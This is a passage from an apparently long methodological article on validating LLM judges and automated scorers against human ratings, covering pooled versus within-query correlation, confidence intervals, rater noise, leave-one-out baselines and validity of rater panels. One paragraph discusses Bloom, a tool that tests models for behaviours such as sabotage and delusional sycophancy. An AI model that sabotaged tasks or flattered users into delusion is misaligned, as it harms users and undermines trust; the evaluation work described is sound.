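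With u = √2, the formula would predict only 0.63 here. This is too low because the scorer makes no errors on the added passages, and because those passages don't have the grade of 1 that the line fitted to the others would give them. Padding can therefore raise the correlation more than the formula predicts. Rankings of systems have a similar weakness. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding systems of varied quality can inflate the correlation.

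A coefficient can be uninformative when the scores vary too little. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* compares GPT-4o's marking of several models' exam answers with human marking. Across the models, the accuracy figures from the two markings correlated at 0.90 in science and 0.60 in mathematics, but at about zero in Japanese. The likely causes, according to the paper, are that the Japanese exam had only four open-ended questions and that the models got about 25% of them right by human marking. When the models' scores differ so little, a correlation near zero hardly shows whether GPT-4o marks Japanese answers well.

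### Correlation within a query and across queries

Most validation samples contain passages for many queries, and researchers often compute one coefficient over all the passages. That coefficient can be high even if the scorer cannot rank the passages for any single query by relevance.

| | Human grades | Automated scores | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Query 2 | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0 |
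| All eight passages | | | 0.90 |

This scorer recognises that the passages for query 2 are better than those for query 1, and nothing else.

The coefficient within queries is the one that matters for evaluating search, because a search engine ranks passages for one query at a time. Measures of search quality assess the ranking for each query and then average over queries. When two engines answer the same queries, a scorer that rates passages too high on one query does so for both engines, so the error largely cancels out of the comparison. The pooled coefficient is relevant to other purposes, such as finding the queries that an engine answers badly.

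The pooled coefficient is a weighted sum of two correlations:

r = √(B_x B_y) × r_between + √(W_x W_y) × r_within

B_x and B_y are the shares of the variance in the human and automated scores that lie between queries, and W_x and W_y are the shares within queries. The correlation between the two sets of query averages is r_between, and r_within is the correlation after subtracting each query's average from its scores. In the example, 90% of the variance in both sets of scores lies between queries, so r = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

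*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured both coefficients on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt. The reference scores came with the dataset and may not be human ratings. The pooled r was 0.47, but the r within prompts was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the formula above, agreement about which prompts get higher average scores contributes roughly 0.41 of the pooled 0.47.

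Landesberg then used the judge to pick the best of the four answers. Its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect picks would have brought over random choice, partly because the judge gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of the comparisons within a prompt.

Machine translation provides a more extreme case, with source texts in place of queries. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) includes a scorer whose only input is the source text. It gives every translation of a text the same score, so its correlation within source texts is 0. Yet its pooled r with human scores of English–German translations was 0.26, compared with 0.15 for BLEU, a long-established measure that does use the translation. Presumably some texts are harder to translate than others, and the scorer had learned from earlier human ratings to predict which ones.

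Scorers that read the translation also correlate less with human scores when the source text no longer helps predict them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, averaged correlations over many scorers and pairs of translation systems. On six datasets, the average correlation with human scores was between 0.27 and 0.43 for single translations, and between 0.17 and 0.25 for the difference in score between two systems' translations of the same text. Some of this drop probably comes from rating errors, since a difference contains the errors for two translations instead of one.

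Pooling can also make a scorer look worse than it is. Suppose people grade four passages for each of two queries, and the grades for each query are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The scorer gives the same passages 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the first query but 3, 4, 5 and 6 for the second. The pooled r is only 0.60, but r within each query is 1, so it would be wrong to reject this scorer for ranking the passages for a query.

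One can compute r for each query and average the results, but with few passages per query the individual coefficients are unstable, and r is undefined for a query whose passages all get the same score. Dilanni and Deutsch instead take the differences between all pairs of translations of the same text, pool the differences from all texts and compute one r. If every text has the same number of translations, the result equals r_within as defined above.

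Papers need to name the method they used to calculate the correlation. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), the main annual comparison of translation scorers traditionally calculated a correlation within each source text and averaged the results. The comparison pooled all translations in 2021, and in 2022 it used both methods and a third that groups translations by system.

### Sampling error and p-values

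Even with well-chosen items, a sample gives only an estimate of r. The usual 95% confidence interval uses Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. For n independent items, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). The limits for z are 1.96 standard errors on either side of it, and they are then converted back into correlations. For r = 0.80 on 50 items, z is 1.099 and its standard error is 0.146, so the limits for z are 0.813 and 1.384, and the interval for r runs from 0.67 to 0.88.

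| Independent items | 95% interval for r = 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

These intervals are often too narrow because Fisher's method is designed for normally distributed scores, and ratings rarely are. For Qwen2.5-7B's r of 0.34 on 300 answers, the method gives an interval of 0.24 to 0.44. Tiwari used the bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the data with replacement and computing r for each, and got 0.18 to 0.49.

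Items that share a query or source text widen the interval further. If a scorer misunderstands a query, it will probably misjudge several of its passages, so ten passages for one query provide less information than ten passages for ten queries. A rule of thumb from survey sampling is to divide n by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of items per query and c, usually between 0 and 1, measures how alike items from the same query are in their effect on the coefficient. With 50 passages from five queries and c = 0.2, the sample is equivalent to about 18 independent items, and the interval for r = 0.80 grows to 0.53 to 0.92. It is better to bootstrap whole queries, as Landesberg did with prompts, but this requires at least a few dozen queries.

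Many papers report a p-value instead of an interval. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if the true correlation were zero. As Bland and Altman pointed out, a small p-value shows only that the two sets of scores are related, and even a weak relation can produce one. With 100 items, an r of 0.20 is significant at the 5% level, and with 1,000 items, an r of 0.07 is enough.

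*Using GPT for Relevancy Judgements*, an early test of search relevance scores by the consultancy OpenSource Connections, compared GPT-3.5's grades for 100 query–product pairs from the retailer Home Depot with average human ratings. Spearman's ρ was 0.344, with a p-value of 0.00045 but a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.51. The consultancy sensibly concluded that such models were not a drop-in replacement for people.

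*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports a much better coefficient but draws the wrong inference from its p-value. An LLM judge and human raters scored 100 outputs for factual accuracy, and their scores correlated at r = 0.884 (p = 3.4 × 10⁻³⁴). The paper cites its p-values as evidence that the judge is reliable and highly consistent with people, but the evidence for that is the coefficient and its interval of about 0.83 to 0.92. The raters scored the first 100 outputs in the dataset instead of a random sample, so if the outputs are in any systematic order, the coefficient and interval may not hold for the rest.

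### What published validations rest on

The healthcare review, the broadest survey of such coefficients, covers 134 studies, 13 of which supply the correlations, ten as Pearson's r and three as Spearman's ρ. Most of the low values came from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts that the judges scored on several criteria. GPT-4o reached only 0.48 on counselling responses. High values came from tasks such as scoring clinical skills, where GPT-4 reached 0.92. The review could not isolate the effect of any one design choice, because the studies also differed in their validation samples and in whose ratings served as the reference.

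Sample sizes vary widely, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025) is at the upper end, with 1,994 items and three human annotations of each. It tested 54 language models and required an r of at least 0.80, which 36 reached. The cut-off is meaningful with so many items because the interval around 0.80 is only about 0.03 wide. On 50 items, a model with a true correlation of 0.75 would often pass.

Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stateful Discovery*, used an LLM judge to score claims that AI agents had drawn from scientific datasets. The judge scored how well the evidence supported each claim and how much the claim added to understanding. For each criterion, two annotators with PhD-level training rated 120 claims, balanced across the five agents and spread over many tasks. Chen and colleagues also stratified the sample by the judge's scores, which ensured that it included claims at every level. If they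 took more claims with rare scores than a random draw would have, scores vary more in the sample than in the full set of claims, and the sample's coefficients probably overstate the correlation in the full set.

AI behaviour testing uses the same kind of validation. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic that invents scenarios to test whether a model shows a given behaviour, such as sabotage or delusional sycophancy. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the scores of 11 judge models with those labels. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation (ρ = 0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (ρ = 0.75).

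The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each. Some of the correlation could come from behaviours that are generally more pronounced than others, as with the pooled queries, but the sample is too small to check. Chance also tends to inflate the highest of 11 coefficients. If all 11 judges had a true correlation of 0.80 and independent sampling errors, the highest coefficient on 40 transcripts would average about 0.88. The actual inflation is smaller, because the judges scored the same transcripts and their errors are partly shared. Gupta and colleagues add that they had refined the prompts on the failures of the two winning models, which probably helped those models.

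They also explain that the extremes of the score distribution matter more for their purpose than the whole distribution, because Bloom usually counts the transcripts that score 7 or more. Opus and the human labellers agreed most consistently on low and high scores. This supports using Opus as the judge for clear cases, but a sample with many clear cases also has a wide spread of scores, which raises ρ.

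In some papers each point in the correlation is a whole model. In *PaperFlow*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran their program for recommending scientific papers with 14 different language models and compared automatic and human scores. From r = 0.963 they concluded that the automatic scores are a reliable proxy for human judgment. But all 14 automatic scores lie between 63.68 and 64.96 out of 100, so the comparison is little evidence of how well automatic scores would match human ones for a clearly better or worse recommender. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) correlates the scores of five models and describes a ρ of 0.60 as moderate alignment, but with so few models, almost any true correlation is compatible with that result.

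| Validation | Points in the correlation | Coefficient | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* | 5 models | ρ = 0.60 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| Wang and colleagues | 14 models | r = 0.963 | 0.88 to 0.99 |
| Gupta and colleagues, best judge | 40 transcripts | ρ = 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| OpenSource Connections | 100 query–product pairs | ρ = 0.344 | 0.16 to 0.51 |
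| *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, factual accuracy | 100 outputs | r = 0.884 | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Chen and colleagues, added understanding | 120 claims | ρ = 0.782 | 0.70 to 0.84 |
| Chen and colleagues, support by evidence | 120 claims | ρ = 0.687 | 0.58 to 0.77 |

The intervals come from Fisher's formula, treat ρ like r and assume independent points, so most of them are probably too narrow.

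### A sampling design

Suppose a research group can afford human ratings of 300 passages and wants to use its scorer to compare search engines. It should take all 300 from the results that these engines return for real queries, because those are the passages the scorer will grade. For example, it could draw 60 queries at random and then five passages for each query.

More queries with fewer passages each would make the items more independent. But subtracting each query's average uses up one item per query, so 150 queries with two passages each would leave only 150 items' worth of information about the order within queries, compared with 240 for 60 queries. With 240, if r within queries is 0.80, the interval is about 0.75 to 0.84, provided that the passages of a query have nothing else in common.

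High grades may be rare. With the mix of grades that TREC assessors used in the past, 300 random passages would include only about 18 of grade 3. The group can't select passages by human grade before anyone has rated them, but it can run the scorer on all of them first and draw more of those with high automated scores. It must then weight each passage by one divided by its chance of selection when calculating r. Otherwise, r will usually be too high because the sample is more varied than the real search results.

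The group should choose its prompt and model on a separate set of queries. Using different passages for the same queries isn't enough, because a prompt may happen to suit those queries. The group should then fix the scorer and run the final comparison only once.

Besides the pooled r, the report should give r within queries, with an interval from a bootstrap that resamples whole queries. It should also give the standard deviation of the human scores, overall and within queries. Another team whose search results are more alike can then roughly estimate the correlation to expect by dividing its own within-query standard deviation by the published one and using the result as u in the formula for r′.

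## How reliable the human ratings are, and whose they are

The formulas so far assume that the human ratings are correct, but raters disagree with each other and even with themselves. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which assessors who saw a document a second time agreed with their own first label only 52% of the time. They also used older TREC data to calculate a κ of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors. Random disagreement lowers even a perfect scorer's correlation with the ratings, by an amount we can estimate. It is worse if the raters agree with each other but measure something other than what the researcher wants, because the usual agreement statistics don't reveal this.

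### How rater noise lowers a correlation

Suppose each human score x is the sum of a true score t and a random error e, where "true" means only the average score the item would get from an unlimited number of raters of the same kind. Suppose also that the automated score y is the sum of a stable part s and an error f that changes from run to run. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to t and s, they increase the variances of x and y, and so the denominator of Pearson's formula, but the covariance of x and y still equals that of t and s.

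The reliability of the human scores, R_x, is Var(t)/Var(x), and R_y is the same ratio for the scorer. Replacing Var(x) with Var(t)/R_x and Var(y) with Var(s)/R_y in Pearson's formula gives

observed r = true r × √(R_x × R_y)

where "true r" is the correlation between t and s. Charles Spearman, after whom the rank coefficient is named, published this result in 1904, and statisticians call the effect attenuation. If a scorer has a true correlation of 0.9 and always repeats its own scores, but the reference is a single rater with a reliability of 0.5, the observed r will be about 0.64.

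An LLM judge can be noisy too. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had three models each score the same summaries 20 times with random sampling switched on. For relevance, each model's agreement with itself was between 0.74 and 0.79 on Krippendorff's α, a coefficient for any number of raters that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) corrects for noise in both the human data and the model's predictions, and estimates a model's reliability as the average correlation between the predictions of ten variants of it. This makes sense for studying what a kind of model has learned. When deciding whether to replace raters, one should correct only for the human noise, because the scorer will be just as noisy when it grades the remaining passages, whereas the raters' errors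 affect only the test.

### Panels of several raters and the ceiling

Averaging k raters leaves the variance of the true scores unchanged and divides the variance of the errors by k, provided that the raters err independently. If R₁ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average is

R_k = kR₁ / [1 + (k − 1)R₁]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. A scorer that reproduced the true scores exactly would correlate with the average at √R_k, so √R_k is the ceiling on the correlation.

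| Reliability of one rater | 1 rater | 2 raters | 3 raters | 5 raters | 16 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

SummEval, a widely used benchmark of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, is a real example. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including relevance (how well the summary picks out the important content). *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) estimates the reliability of a single expert's relevance ratings at 0.453. For three experts, the formula gives 3 × 0.453 / (1 + 2 × 0.453), or 0.713, and the ceiling is 0.845 (calculated from unrounded figures).

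The largest LLM judge in the same paper correlated with the experts' average rating at r = 0.594. Dividing that by the ceiling gives about 0.70, an estimate of how strongly the judge would correlate with perfectly reliable ratings of the same kind. Rater noise therefore explains only about a quarter of the gap between 0.594 and 1.

R₁ is usually estimated from the correlation between single raters. Another method is to split the raters into two halves, correlate the halves' averages and apply the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 to get the reliability of the full panel. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) does this for ratings of how safe streets look in photographs. The halves correlated at 0.356, which gives a reliability of 0.525 for the full panel, compared with 0.138 for a single rating. The model's r with the human averages was 0.262. Correcting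 for noise in the ratings raises it only to 0.36, so the noise explains only part of the model's poor result.

These methods are awkward if some items have more ratings than others, or if people disagree more about some items. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a version of the ceiling for such data:

ceiling = √[1 − (average of sᵢ²/mᵢ) / (variance of the item averages)]

Here mᵢ is the number of ratings of item i and sᵢ² is their variance. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. He tested the formula on four datasets by splitting each dataset's raters into halves and using one half to predict the correlation between the halves. The predictions were within 0.04 of the actual correlations.

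Cumlin also shows how the ceiling helps explain a weak result. A program that rates the sound quality of speech recordings had an r of 0.873 with human ratings, and the ceiling was 0.954. On recordings with short bursts of distortion, r fell to 0.392 and the ceiling fell to 0.701. Dividing each r by its ceiling gives 0.92 and 0.56, so the program did perform worse on the distorted recordings, but the drop is smaller than the drop in r before the correction.

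Like r, reliability depends on how varied the items are, so the ceiling it sets on r has to be computed from the same items. If r is computed within queries, the ceiling must be too. Both numbers are estimates, so a model can exceed the ceiling by chance, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) points out.

The assumption that raters' errors are independent can also fail. The SummEval experts rated in two rounds, and in the second they could see each other's first-round scores. Their α rose from 0.41 to 0.71. If part of that rise came from experts moving towards each other's scores rather than correcting mistakes, the ceiling is too high and the corrected correlation of 0.70 is too low.

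### Comparing the scorer with a person

Researchers often compare how well a scorer correlates with human raters to how well the raters correlate with each other. They can easily make this comparison unfair by correlating the scorer with a panel's average rating but each rater with only one other rater. The average contains much less noise than one person's ratings, so it is easier to correlate with.

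If all raters are equally reliable, two of them correlate at R₁, the reliability of a single rater. One rater correlates with the average of k others at √(R₁ × R_k), where R_k is the reliability of that average. With R₁ = 0.5, two people would correlate at 0.50, but one person would correlate at about 0.69 with the average of 16 others. An automated scorer that correlated at 0.60 with that average would seem better than a human rater if compared with the 0.50, but it would be worse than a human rater compared with the same average.

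Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, unfairly compare an AI judge's agreement with averaged human ratings to the agreement between individual raters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16 practising managers scored ten pieces of AI-written business advice on four criteria. Claude's scores correlated with the managers' average scores at ρ = 0.715, while the average correlation between two managers was ρ = 0.158. Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that Claude matches the experts' collective opinion more consistently than any single expert matches another.

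A fair comparison, known as leave-one-out, correlates each manager with the average of the other 15. The result can be estimated from the published figures. If R₁ is 0.158, the average of 15 managers has a reliability of 0.74, and one manager would correlate with it at √(0.158 × 0.74), or about 0.34. This estimate is rough because the formula is meant for Pearson's r and assumes that the managers are interchangeable.

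The judge is still well ahead of the typical manager, but by 0.37 instead of 0.56. The claim about "any single expert" goes too far, because the correlations between pairs of managers ranged from −0.24 to 0.88. The average correlation between managers is probably low partly because they scored nearly everything high (4.58 out of 5 on average), which left little variation to agree on. The judge averaged 3.53 and was within one point of the managers' average only 57.5% of the time.

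*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, reports the fair comparison. Crowdworkers assessed each of 900 responses about five times. Agreement (α) between OpenAI's o3 and the workers' average was 0.583, compared with 0.320 between one worker and the average of the others. An automated judge can therefore agree with the average rating more closely than a typical rater does, at least when the raters are crowdworkers.

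Each rater should be compared with an average that excludes their own ratings. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024), a thesis on brain imaging, explains that including them makes the baseline too high, while excluding them makes it slightly too low because the average uses less data. The overestimate can be large in a small panel. With three raters and R₁ = 0.5, each rater correlates at 0.82 with the average of all three, but at only 0.58 with the average of the other two.

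On SummEval, the result depends on the criterion.

| Criterion | Judge with the average of three experts | One expert with the average of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.594 | 0.595 |
| Coherence | 0.568 | 0.722 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.605 | 0.934 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.794 |

On relevance, Narayanan's judge is about as good as one more expert, or slightly worse, since it was compared with the average of three experts instead of two. On the other criteria it is clearly worse. The leave-one-out figure shows how well a typical rater does, which is also the basis of some formal tests for replacing raters, while the ceiling shows how well a perfect scorer would do.

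### Items on which people disagree

Elangovan and colleagues examined how disagreement among raters affects these comparisons. They sorted items by how many raters had given the majority or median label, then calculated α among the raters and between the majority or median label and the judge's. Besides SummEval, they used MNLI, a dataset in which five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

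| Items | α among people | α between judge and majority or median |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, all | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| MNLI, all five people agree (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| MNLI, at most three of five agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| SummEval relevance, all | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| SummEval relevance, all three experts agree (14%) | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| SummEval relevance, all three differ (19%) | −0.09 | 0.32 |

The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet for MNLI and Mistral Large 2 for SummEval. Both do much worse than people on items where people agree, and look better only on items where people disagree. Over all items, they seem about as good as people. The judges also agree less with the human label on the disputed items, and look better there only because agreement among people falls even further.

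In a simulation, even a program that labelled at random could appear to do better than people on items they disagreed about. When two people disagree, a third label can't agree with them less than they agree with each other, since it matches either one of them or neither. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately by how much people agree.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, accept this advice but question the comparison. Elangovan and colleagues compare the agreement among individual people with the judge's agreement with a pooled label, which is the unfair comparison again. Elangovan and colleagues also use the same ratings to sort the items and to measure human agreement, so three people are bound to agree poorly on items selected because those three differed.

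He and colleagues reanalysed three software benchmarks, using the best judge from each original study. The raters had assessed code summaries, the messages programmers attach to changes, and code readability. The new baseline compares each rater's ratings with the median of the other raters' ratings.

| Benchmark and criterion | Among people | Judge with median | Held-out person with median of the others |
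|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries in Java, adequacy | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Code summaries in Python, adequacy | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Messages, why it changed | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

All figures are α values. On the last two criteria, the judge's α is higher than the human raters' in the usual comparison but lower in the fair one, although the difference for readability is not statistically significant.

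For ratings of how well disputed messages explained the reason for a change, GPT-4's α was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among people. The held-out person reached 0.57, so most of GPT-4's lead came from the easier target. When He and colleagues used three raters to identify the disputed messages and the other three to evaluate GPT-4, the lead was only 0.03.

The code summaries had only three raters each, so the researchers called a summary disputed if two raters differed on it and treated the third as the judge. This human judge led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same summaries against the same two raters, led by only 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python. A lead of this kind is therefore no evidence that a model judges disputed items better than people do.

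The two papers agree that a judge's apparent lead on disputed items is misleading, but they differ on how to read the results where people agree. Elangovan and colleagues reason that if a judge approximated the human majority, its shortfall would disappear on unanimous items. But a person would also fall short on those items. When He and colleagues selected the unanimous messages by five raters' scores and tested the sixth rater on them, that person's α was 0.93 for what had changed and 0.76 for why, instead of 1.00. GPT-4 still did significantly worse. For readability, the same method cut the judge's shortfall on the least disputed code from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant. Judges do fall short where people agree, but comparing them with a perfect 1.00 exaggerates the shortfall, by an unknown amount on MNLI and SummEval.

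The overall result did not change when He and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer than the original judges, or either of two methods that combine several agents. None of these beat the original judges in more than four of nine comparisons. CodeVisionary, a method in which several agents negotiate a score, was one exception to the human lead. Its α for readability was 0.52, and it was significantly ahead of the held-out person in the check with separately selected items.

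### A reliable panel that measures something else

All of these corrections treat whatever the raters have in common as the truth. Narayanan's study shows how badly that can fail. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every SummEval summary, using the same instructions and criteria. The SummEval paper had already reported almost no correlation between the two groups and used only the experts' ratings. Narayanan tested what this disagreement means for an LLM judge.

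The 1,600 summaries come from 16 systems that each summarised the same 100 articles. The judges were six versions of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Narayanan calculated each score as the average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probabilities the model assigned to them, instead of asking the model to write a score. The table shows the results for the largest model.

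| Criterion | Judge with experts | Judge with crowdworkers | Experts with crowdworkers | Reliability of the three experts | Reliability of the five crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.568 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.792 | 0.829 |
| Consistency | 0.605 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.964 | 0.831 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.889 | 0.824 |
| Relevance | 0.594 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.713 | 0.822 |

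The same scores of the same summaries thus correlate at r = 0.43 to 0.61 with one panel's ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the other's. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers did not answer at random. For relevance, their average was more reliable than the experts' average.

From the smallest model to the largest, the judge's average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so a weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowdworkers either.

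Correcting for noise makes almost no difference. The crowdworkers' relevance ratings have a ceiling of 0.907, so the judge's r rises from 0.073 to 0.080. To see why the correction can't help, split each rating into three unrelated parts: q + b + e. Here q is relevance as the researcher means it, b is anything else to which all the raters respond in the same way, such as how interesting the article is, and e is individual error. The reliability of one rater is then

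R₁ = [Var(q) + Var(b)] / [Var(q) + Var(b) + Var(e)]

Since b appears in the numerator, reliability can be high even if q accounts for very little of the variance in the ratings. Suppose the three variances are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. One rater has a reliability of 0.5, and the average of five has a reliability of 0.83 and a ceiling of 0.91. But a scorer that measured q perfectly would have a correlation of only √(0.1/0.6), or 0.41, with that average. Correcting for unreliability raises this to 0.45, the same correlation that an unlimited number of raters would give. A scorer that also responded to b would correlate more strongly with the ratings, although it would be a worse measure of relevance.

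Ratings are reliable if new raters of the same kind would give the same ratings, and valid if they measure what the researcher wants to know. Agreement within one panel is evidence only about reliability.

To check a benchmark that ranks systems, Narayanan suggests calculating how much of the variation in its ratings depends on which system wrote the summary. The share was 18% to 34% for the experts but about 1% for the crowdworkers, no more than random shuffling would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings would therefore be useless for ranking the 16 systems. They did depend on the article, which explained 11% to 16% of the variation, compared with 6% under shuffling. Passing the check isn't enough, because raters could also distinguish systems by something irrelevant, such as length.

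The study does not establish why the expert and crowdworker panels differ, or that the experts are right. The crowdworkers rated once and anonymously, whereas the experts had a second round, so the difference may come from the procedure as much as from the people. Narayanan ruled out that the crowdworkers were mainly rating length or what the experts saw as overall quality. The automated judges all came from one model family and used one prompt template.

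The study also covers only one dataset. Of the 13 resources Narayanan examined, only SummEval had the separate panels and other data needed to repeat the analysis for single items. Narayanan does cite a similar result from machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems differently and automated scorers could match the professionals more closely.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two other judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with experts and crowdworkers on the same four criteria. Both judges agreed with the experts more than the crowdworkers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. For consistency, Gemma 3 had an α of 0.65 with the experts, while the crowdworkers had −0.35. On fluency, both judges had a negative α with the experts, whereas Narayanan's judge had an r of 0.43. These results may be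 compatible, because the two judges gave much lower fluency scores than the experts, which lowers α but does not affect r.

### Searchers' own labels as the standard

For web search, the natural person to rate results is the one who typed the query. Thomas and colleagues used this standard at Bing in their 2023 study. Their collection had about 2.5 million pairs of results, from about ten languages and fifty countries. Employees, contractors and members of the public had marked results of their own searches as good, neutral or bad, at or near the time of searching. A labeller was correct on a pair if it gave a higher score to the result the searcher preferred.

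By this standard, GPT-4 beat Microsoft's employees, the typical crowdworkers and even the best crowdworkers, who were 19% more accurate than the typical ones. The team could not have found this with only third-party labels as the standard, because every disagreement with those labels would have counted as the model's error. Thomas and colleagues give the example of labellers who don't realise that some people use a query just to reach a particular website, and so give that website no credit. Hiring more of these labellers doesn't help. In the formula above, their misunderstanding is part of b.

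Thomas and colleagues note that misleading captions and unreliable websites can also sway searchers, so Microsoft staff reviewed the collection. The team had also chosen the model and prompt for their agreement with searchers, while training could steer crowdworkers toward that agreement only indirectly, through guidelines.

The company then retrained parts of its ranking software with the model's labels, and the team reports that this produced about six months' worth of improvement in one step. Trained assessors relabelled a sample every week. Their disagreement with the model rarely changed much, and when it did, the model turned out on investigation to be right as often as the assessors.

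The UMBRELA toolkit and the dispute over replacing TREC's assessors followed in 2024. The TREC comparisons measure how closely a model's grades match those of NIST assessors, not the preferences of people who needed the answer. When a model and an assessor disagree, the comparisons can't show which one a searcher would agree with, so the model's lead over human raters at Bing does not carry over to TREC's assessors.

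### Items with more than one defensible rating

Even for the right raters, a passage may not have a single correct grade. If it only touches on one of the topics in a query, and the instructions don't say how much coverage is enough, grades of 2 and 3 may both be reasonable. A careful rater who has to choose will pick one for reasons that have little to do with the passage.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare this usual method, called forced choice, with asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. They describe the forced choices on an item as

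O = F × E × θ

where θ gives the share of raters who, on careful reflection, would accept each possible set of answers. E is a table of the probabilities of careless mistakes, and F contains the probabilities with which people choose each answer from the set they accept. O gives the resulting shares of "yes" and "no". Different combinations of F and θ can produce the same O. If five of ten raters say that a passage is relevant, they may be split into two firm camps, or all ten may consider both answers reasonable.

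This can lead a researcher to choose the wrong judge. Suppose all ten raters consider both "yes" and "no" acceptable, but eight of them say "no" out of caution, so "no" becomes the reference. A judge that accepts only "no" then scores better on this item than one that accepts both answers, as the raters do, but tends to say "yes".

Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge chosen by the usual validation performed up to 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. They measured performance by how well the labels served their purpose, such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how many are toxic. The loss may be larger or smaller for graded relevance, where neighbouring grades are closer in meaning than "toxic" and "not toxic".

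The Spearman–Brown formula treats all disagreement as error that would average out with more raters. If half the raters firmly believe that a passage deserves a 1 and the other half a 3, a large panel will give it a very reliable average of 2, which none of them would accept. That average may be good enough for ranking systems by average opinion. For single labels, Guerdan and colleagues' approach is better: raters mark all the grades they consider reasonable, at least on part of the sample, and the evaluator checks how often the scorer's grade is among them.

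## From scores on single items to rankings of systems

In Narayanan's study, the largest judge's scores for single summaries correlated with the experts' relevance ratings at about 0.6. Papers that compare whole systems often report correlations of 0.9 or more, sometimes for scorers whose item-level correlations are far below 0.6. Both figures can be correct, because averaging over many items removes most of the errors that lower the item-level correlation. But averaging leaves some kinds of error in place, and the system-level correlation also depends on how much the systems differ in quality.

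### Why averages agree better than single scores

Suppose several systems each return many passages. A passage's human score is x = s + e and its automated score is y = s + f, where s is the quality of the system, which is the same for all its passages, and e and f are everything else that affects the respective scores. Suppose also that s has a variance of 0.1 across systems, e and f each have a variance of 0.9, and all three are unrelated.

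The covariance of x and y is then 0.1, the variance of s. Both scores have a variance of 1, so r over single items is 0.10. Now average each system's scores over 100 passages. The variance of s is still 0.1, but the variances of e and f fall to 0.009, and r between the averages is 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92. If V is the variance of s, N the variance of e and of f, and n the number of passages per system, the correlation between the averages is

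r = V / (V + N/n)

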